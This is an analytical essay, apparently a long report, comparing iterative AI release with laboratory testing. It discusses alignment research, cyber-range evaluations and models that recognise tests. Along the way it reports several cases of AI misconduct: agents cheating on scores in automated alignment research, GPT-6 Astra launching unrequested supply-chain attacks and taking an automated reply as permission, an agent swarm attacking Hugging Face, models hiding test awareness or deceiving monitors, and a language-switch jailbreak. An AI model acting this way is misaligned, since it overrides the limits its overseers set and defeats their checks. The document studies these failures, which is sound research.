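The best-known case that lessons do carry over is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of the company's philosophy from March 2025. It concerns the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

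1. Progress is continuous. The first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. The next system will therefore resemble the present one.
3. What people learn about the present system's risks will therefore help them make the next one safe.
4. Some of those lessons appear only in real use, so releasing systems step by step makes AI safer.

OpenAI contrasts this with a discontinuous world, where AGI arrives in one leap and developers can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with great caution. The company says it used to hold this view and at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because of it.

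Even if AI systems grow steadily more useful, as OpenAI describes, lessons from one system may not carry over to the next, because a slightly more useful system may fail in quite different ways. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its success rate on a single step improves from 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of completing the attack rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Steady progress on single steps would therefore appear as a jump in completed attacks.

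Lessons can also arrive too late. Suppose researchers need six months to study a model and build a safeguard from what they find. The safeguard will be one generation behind if the developer releases a new model every six months, and three generations behind if it releases one every two months, even if progress is smooth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a similar reason, among others, for slowing down. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

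OpenAI qualifies its own argument by calling insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In the same statement, it describes its chain-of-thought models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, as a new paradigm, so the qualification already applied to products it was selling. OpenAI also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might test them in secure settings, give access only to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. With these exceptions, the argument supports releasing a model only if it is close to the last one.

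In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, given proper precautions, but rejects the assumption behind it. He expects phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. He thinks OpenAI has plausibly passed several already, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI could reply that none of those releases caused a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz argues that when abilities grow exponentially, a company that responds only to effects it can already observe will respond too late. He supports iterative deployment only if the company also uses it to work out when to stop.

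He also doubts that OpenAI's layers of protection are as independent as they look. The company trains a model to behave well, tests it, monitors it after release and investigates abuse, so that every layer would have to fail before anyone came to harm. If four layers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, they all fail together one time in 10,000. But a model that can deceive its testers can probably deceive its monitors too. If the failures always coincide, they all fail one time in ten. Developers could watch these layers work on weaker models for years without learning how often they would all fail on a stronger one.

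Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history in its account of GPT-2, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected that OpenAI had already practised iterative deployment with GPT-2, publishing it in stages and sharing what it learned at each one, and that this hadn't required anyone to believe in a sudden leap. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought OpenAI's account encouraged the company to release models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Mowshowitz adds that the caution looks silly only in hindsight, because its purpose was to find out what the model would do while OpenAI could still switch it off.

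OpenAI has since changed the passage. In the version Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI described the caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. It now describes the caution as "outsized" and adds that safety lessons come from that caution. If Brundage is right, GPT-2 is a good precedent for releasing models in steps, but not for treating caution as the opposite of learning.

### How trial and error can fail

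John Wentworth works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he grants that humanity will probably survive if AI can be developed the way most technology is, by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He concludes that anyone worried about extinction should study the cases where this method fails. His advice doesn't show that such cases are likely.

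| Why trial and error fails | Wentworth's example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI abilities jump suddenly | The first system after the jump can do irreparable damage |
| Deception | An AI behaves well to mislead its developers | Developers can judge it only by its behaviour |
| Hidden faults | Programmers paid to reduce error messages let the software fail silently | The remedy removes the signs of a fault and leaves the fault |
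| The wrong question | A cheap fusion generator turns out to be easy to convert into a bomb | Nobody asks before the plans have spread |
| Delay | Leaded petrol | Harm takes longer to appear than the product takes to spread |

Wentworth worries mainly about hidden faults, and he applies this worry to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. If the raters consistently overlook some kind of mistake, the training will not remove it and may even encourage it. The developer then sees fewer problems after each round and concludes that the model is improving. This can happen without a sudden leap in capability, since weak models can have the same problem. The risk is serious for a developer who relies on ratings alone, but much smaller for one who keeps some tests out of the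 training.

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the following year physicians, including Alice Hamilton, warned against its use. Companies sold it anyway, and its harm to the public took decades of widespread use to show. Wentworth infers from that delay that nobody could have seen the problem by testing the fuel in a laboratory, but the early warnings weaken his case. The failure to act on them did at least as much damage as a lack of warnings, and a longer trial would not have fixed that failure.

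### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against relying on trial and error. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he writes that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Developers can gather information from weaker systems beforehand, but in his view nobody would survive a failure on that try to learn from it. He expects that people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

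A single try can succeed if earlier tests resemble it. NASA landed Viking 1 on Mars at its first attempt, after testing the parachute high above the Earth, where the air is about as thin as on Mars. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a second claim, that decisive problems will not show up in weaker systems. He reasons that developers have to train a system in safe conditions and then trust it in dangerous ones. A more intelligent system has more options, possibly including a real chance to overpower its developers, so a problem may first appear, or return after a repair, only when the system has those options.

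Yudkowsky estimates how many problems would come too late by supposing that one of them, an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is, falls in the middle of the order in which such problems emerge. About half would then appear after it. He offers this as a guess made in ignorance, and it is too uncertain to rely on heavily. He also considers whether researchers could deliberately provoke the later problems early. They would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find remedies that still work when the real ones arrive.

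Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he denies that developers cannot learn from failures before it. He argues that they can build and study small models of the failures they fear. They can also investigate deception in advance and, if they solve it, move on to the problems it would have hidden. He sees no great leap from safe training to dangerous use, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence increases in small steps. For Yudkowsky to be right, at least one of those steps must still be too large, at a point where failure can't be reversed.

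*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), prompted by Wentworth's essay, offers a more hesitant defence of small steps. It starts from a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and accepts correction in familiar settings, then considers whether careful iteration could make that AI accept correction everywhere. It still describes trying to build a correctable superintelligence as reckless and likely to fail.

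Christiano's reply supports laboratory research much better than it supports public release. He expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market will not force them to solve it. Customers who would abandon a chatbot for giving bad answers have no reason to abandon one whose faults will matter only in a stronger successor. Christiano also thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions, because experience will not settle them in time.

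Another reply is that weaker systems will fail first, in ways that people survive and notice. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, defends this view in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She argues that AI could surpass human experts in a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over the world. A takeover might require biological experiments, for instance, which take time however intelligent the AI is. At that stage, she argues, the outcome depends on how people respond. *Contra Collier on IABIED* counters that people may learn something useful from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but they would still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

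One of the book's defenders in that discussion quotes a more modest example. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese still helped them get around the refusals. A safeguard can therefore fail to carry over even from one language to another, though this failure was small enough for people to see and correct. Collier replies that supervision has worked in many other cases, and that the failures are a reason for great care but not proof that control must fail. That seems right. She agrees that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high, and objects only to the certainty in the book's title.

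An early failure helps only if people notice it and have time to act before a larger one. Amodei thinks one incident in 2026 met this test. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei says the incident was one of two things that convinced him to seek a slowdown. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

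Amodei also argues from continuity, since he assumes that the fault will persist as abilities grow. But a fault can carry over even when its remedy does not, as happened with the chatbots. A bad result from today's models is therefore better evidence about their successors than a good result is.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and users have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. He doubted that forecasting would ever solve this problem, so he advised people to prefer technologies that they could still correct later.

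For AI, his advice favours models that run on a company's own servers, which the company can withdraw, over models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) are free to download and cannot be recalled. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction and thinks developers can responsibly take much bolder steps with closed releases, because they have better options if something goes wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits for strong evidence may leave society exposed. This adds a difficulty to Collingridge's, because even if AI never became hard to change, the evidence a regulator waited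 for might be about systems that developers had already replaced.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should respond to uncertainty about AI by preparing to limit damage and recover from it, an approach they call resilience. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to correct errors. They consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe too unreliable to justify restrictions, and prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, such as stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. They also oppose confining powerful models to a few companies, since a fault in one model could then affect everyone who relied on it.

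Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small fault can set off a cascade of others. They compare governing it to responding to a pandemic. Border closures work best at the start, when governments know least about the disease, and may achieve little once it has spread. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves.

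If a cyberattack begins with 100 computers and the number doubles every day, it reaches 12,800 after a week, so a regulator who waits that week faces a problem 128 times as large. If the number doubles only once a year, a week's wait makes the problem about 1 per cent larger. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the slower case, because their evidence is about organisations that choose to adopt AI, such as hospitals and banks, while a cyberattack doesn't depend on its victims' choices. The pandemic analogy fits the fast-growing attack well but not gradual changes in schools or offices.

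The analogy is also limited because epidemiologists know roughly how infections spread, and therefore which borders to close, whereas a regulator acting early on AI may restrict the wrong thing. Kolt and colleagues partly allow for this by asking for rules that adapt to new information. They also suggest that AI systems in closed settings, with few connections to other systems, probably pose less severe risks. A regulator could use this as a guide before anyone fully understands a model.

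Resilience also requires early action, because a hospital has to secure its computers before an attack. Both camps could support better defences now, but they would still disagree about restricting the models. That decision should depend more on how quickly harm is expected to occur than on a general preference for acting early or late.

### What extra time is for

In 2023, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September 2026, he argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 but had since become necessary. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing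 down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The timing of a pause affects how long researchers can study informative models before dangerous ones arrive. Suppose informative models would arrive in year 3 and dangerous ones in year 5. A six-month pause in year 1 delays both, so researchers still have two years to study informative models. A six-month pause in year 4 delays only the dangerous models, so researchers have two and a half years.

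Supporters of experimentation can use this argument, because if developers had stopped for good in 2023, they would still be studying models that were too weak to show how stronger ones behave. Somebody had to build stronger models to make a later delay worthwhile. But the same reasoning could be used every year to postpone a delay, because researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models. Amodei avoids that conclusion only by adding a judgement that the danger is now close.

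Precautionists can also use Amodei's argument. Researchers already have the informative models, so they can learn a great deal without training stronger ones. The argument also does not require a public release, and neither does Howard's argument that people must create advanced AI to understand it.

Amodei probably underrates what a pause in 2023 could have achieved. Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Christiano had all written about deceptive AI in 2022, before any model could demonstrate it convincingly, and Christiano listed theoretical questions that researchers could already work on. Governments could have used the time to write laws. Amodei himself calls more time for public deliberation "surely a good thing", and this was true in 2023 as well as in 2026.

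His case for the present also depends on today's models resembling the dangerous ones. If the worst problems emerge only later, as Yudkowsky expects, researchers in 2026 may be experimenting on bacteria again. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably also require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

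The delays on offer are far shorter. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous abilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, well short of Amodei's own year or two. Amodei presents the wait as a first small step, so it may grow.

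Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out. Research on current models could provide the evidence, but only if Anthropic decides beforehand which findings would make it stop.

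## Laboratory experiments: what can be found before release

Researchers have found important risks and remedies in laboratory experiments that involved no customers. The remedies include two training methods that AI companies later built into their products. Such experiments test the first premise of the experimentation-first case, that developers cannot find important risks and remedies until people use their systems.

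### Two training methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began with video games and simulated robots. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the first was trained to behave in ways the second predicted people would prefer. With about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. Writing a rule to score backflips would have been much harder.

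The same researchers also found a weakness in the method. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping it. The researchers corrected this by adding visual cues for depth. This was the kind of hidden fault that worries Wentworth, and they found it five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI later used the method on language models such as InstructGPT.

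Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022, three months before the company launched its chatbot Claude. They wanted to make a model harmless without asking people to label large numbers of harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles. They then had the model answer provocative requests, criticise its answers using one of the principles and rewrite them, and they trained it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness in reinforcement learning. People still rated the answers for helpfulness.

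### AI agents that search for remedies

Finding a remedy of this kind used to take researchers months, and AI agents can now do part of the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and helping with a disguised harmful request.

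For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed on each of three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined these figures using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores lower than one that closes 30 per cent on all three. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that a further test existed. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

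The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on the hidden test for every fault, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is direct evidence that a remedy can carry over to a larger model, although even the larger models were far smaller than frontier models.

In a test closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, so the result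 provides little evidence about faults outside it.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose remedies for seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

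The agents had an advantage, however. They tried roughly 150 methods and could learn from each score, while the researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at frontier laboratories might have had better ideas.

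The case for using agents is stronger on cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the computers used for training, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. Cheap research makes a delay more productive. Anthropic postponed its next training run for six weeks, and in that time a single team of agents could complete 21 searches of 48 hours each.

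Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

The agents also need a test to work towards, and none exists for a fault that is new or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have measured it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. People and AI agents could then overlook the same mistakes, leaving a developer confident in a remedy that does not work. Chen and colleagues avoided this danger by choosing faults that researchers can already measure. Their success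 is good evidence that a pause would produce remedies for known faults, but much weaker evidence about the late-appearing faults that Yudkowsky fears. Chen and colleagues also expect that work on slow, rare failures may progress more slowly than work on capabilities, where feedback is easier to obtain.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Some risks depend on what people manage to do with a model. Governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person build a dangerous virus, but for years the evidence came mostly from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how people performed in a laboratory.

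The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

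Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, but even that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people reached the step with AI than without it in 21 of them.

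Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They made this estimate after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

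The trial does not settle the later risk, partly because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36 per cent of the time, and a tripling about three-quarters of the time.

The models have also changed since the trial. Participants mostly used systems from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. People are also learning to use the tools better. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Someone with more training might get more out of the same system, because they can recognise wrong suggestions and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues therefore caution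 against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Other features of the study made the work easier than it would be outside the trial. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a single project. The findings therefore cover only separate laboratory skills, and most participants found even those very difficult.

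*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, an odds ratio of 4.16. The two groups scored about the same only on a long-form virology test. A government that had seen only these results would probably have overestimated how much the models of 2025 helped with laboratory work. Specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated it, predicting that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial.

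Laboratory work can therefore correct a fear as well as confirm one, and any risk falls on people who agreed to take part. The participants gave written consent, received hourly pay and worked under a protocol that an ethics board had approved. But the paper appeared six months after the last session. Researchers would have to repeat a trial like this regularly and publish the results faster for it to guide decisions about frontier models.

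### Attacks in a closed simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds imitation networks to test whether models can attack companies, because letting them attack real ones would be irresponsible. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise in which all the targets were simulated. For the test, AISI switched off the filters OpenAI normally uses to block this kind of activity.

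According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of runs. Such attacks harm people by corrupting software they rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked others.

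Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Anyone who relies on a model to ask before it acts therefore also needs a person to read its requests.

These results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often customers would see an attack. All three models faced the same kind of exercise, so the rise from zero to 29.2 per cent is cause for serious concern. But the released version of Astra has filters, and the simulation may have affected the model's behaviour. Signs that nothing real is at stake might make a model more likely to attack, while signs of a safety test might make it less likely to. AISI considers this possible effect of the simulation the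 main limitation, but concludes from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

AISI also found that information from earlier incidents was valuable in assessing the model, and it describes detecting entirely new failures as an open problem. This partly supports the experimentation-first side, since researchers can learn from a real failure what to test for. It supports public release less strongly, because the best-known incidents began in developers' own tests that accidentally reached real systems, as has also happened at AISI.

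A second experiment measured ability using Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

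A jump from no successes to success on every attempt fits Kolt and colleagues' warning that abilities can appear suddenly. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no success rate from which to predict the next one.

AISI's test conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users. However, AISI notes that a larger budget or a skilled human partner could have improved the models' performance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network.

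AISI must also check whether a model has really solved the task. It found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability, according to AISI's summary of its work in July 2026. A model that breaks the rules to get the answer may look more capable than it is, so AISI staff read the transcripts themselves before publishing a result. They believe no cheating has gone undetected, though they cannot guarantee it.

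These tests harmed no outsiders, but the public learned of them late. AISI published the supply-chain results on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI published Astra's release documentation. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. A test can influence a release only if those deciding on the release have the result in time and are willing to act on it.

### Replaying past conversations

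Most safety tests use prompts that researchers have invented or selected because they are difficult. Such prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but they give little idea of how often it will. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI made public in June 2026 to estimate the frequency before release. It has five steps:

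1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the user.
2. They cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. An AI grader counts each known kind, and its rate in the sample becomes the forecast.
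5. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the actual rates with the forecast.

For example, if 20 of 100,000 new replies contain a false claim to have used a tool, the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the other forecasts in hindsight.

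Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The replay estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. They could help a developer decide where to add a safeguard, but they would be too rough for a rule that permits 10 cases per 100,000 and forbids 15.

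A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, did almost as well. Replaying conversations was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and it was no better on average by the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Many rates had barely changed, so the old figures were already close. Among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying was more accurate for 8. The method is therefore most useful when a new model differs from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

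The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of the error to technical differences between the replay and the live service, some of which OpenAI has since removed. Their best success involved the same behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They found in hindsight that their audit would have caught it before that release. This is thin evidence that the audit would catch other faults, because it covers only one, which was fairly common.

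**Rare failures.** Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case, and researchers would need to replay about 30 million to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If the public then held a billion conversations with the model, the failure would happen about 100 times. Oversampling risky conversations could help, but only if researchers know which ones are risky.

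Old conversations contain what people asked of the old model, so they can't show what people will try once a model can do something new, or how a long exchange would have gone if the new model had written every reply. The main experiments also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

**Actions.** An agent may read files, run programs and send messages. If an unreleased agent did these things on live systems during the replay, it could cause the harm the researchers were trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the outside systems' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. With the best set-up, an AI judge asked to pick the genuine record chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected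 from guessing. This is encouraging for routine coding, but an agent might still notice differences that the judge missed.

Outside researchers have less evidence to work with. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a frontier model is often in private conversations that only its developer holds. Williams and colleagues tried substituting a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 per cent of the time. An independent assessor could use such forecasts as a rough check on a company's claims.

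Replaying conversations also depends on an earlier release, because a company without users has no conversations to replay. This is a point in favour of learning from public use. But once a developer has the conversations, it can test many later models on them without exposing anyone to those models, which removes one reason to release each new model early.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it, so its test results can be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

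In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that the share of test cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Williams and colleagues later measured GPT-5.2's test awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a record came from a test, searched the written reasoning for remarks about an alignment test, and searched it for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how others will grade or supervise the answer. The last column below covers tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

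| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

The copy could identify almost every scheming test when asked, but the model itself mentioned being tested in only about a quarter of them. Nobody knows how often it recognised a test without saying so, which greatly affects how to interpret the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1 per cent when it believes it is a test. If it recognises only the tests it mentions, researchers will observe misbehaviour in about 7.6 per cent of cases, fairly close to the real rate, but if it recognises all of them, they will observe 1 per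 cent and underestimate the rate tenfold.

Researchers can look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning only while that reasoning is honest and readable. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave important steps out of it or learn to hide what they intend. A developer could then see fewer mentions of testing and wrongly conclude that its tests had become more convincing.

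Even a closed computer system can reveal its purpose. In April 2026, AISI described placing an agent in a sealed environment and trying to hide who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

OpenAI has become more careful about what it concludes when tests find no failures. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It asked readers to consider such results together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

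Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem for everyday use, because a real person wrote the user's messages, but they help little with the rarest and most dangerous situations. OpenAI has no large store of ordinary chats in which a model had a real chance to take over a computer network, so researchers have to invent such scenarios, and models recognise invented scenarios most easily.

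## The record of deployed systems: what use revealed and which safeguards followed

AI companies have often reported that they found a problem only after people began using a system. Much of the evidence for learning by release comes from six episodes between 2019 and 2026, five involving OpenAI and one involving Anthropic. Most of what outsiders know about these episodes comes from the companies. An episode supports wide release only if a smaller or closed trial would have missed the problem.

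### GPT-2: a release in four steps

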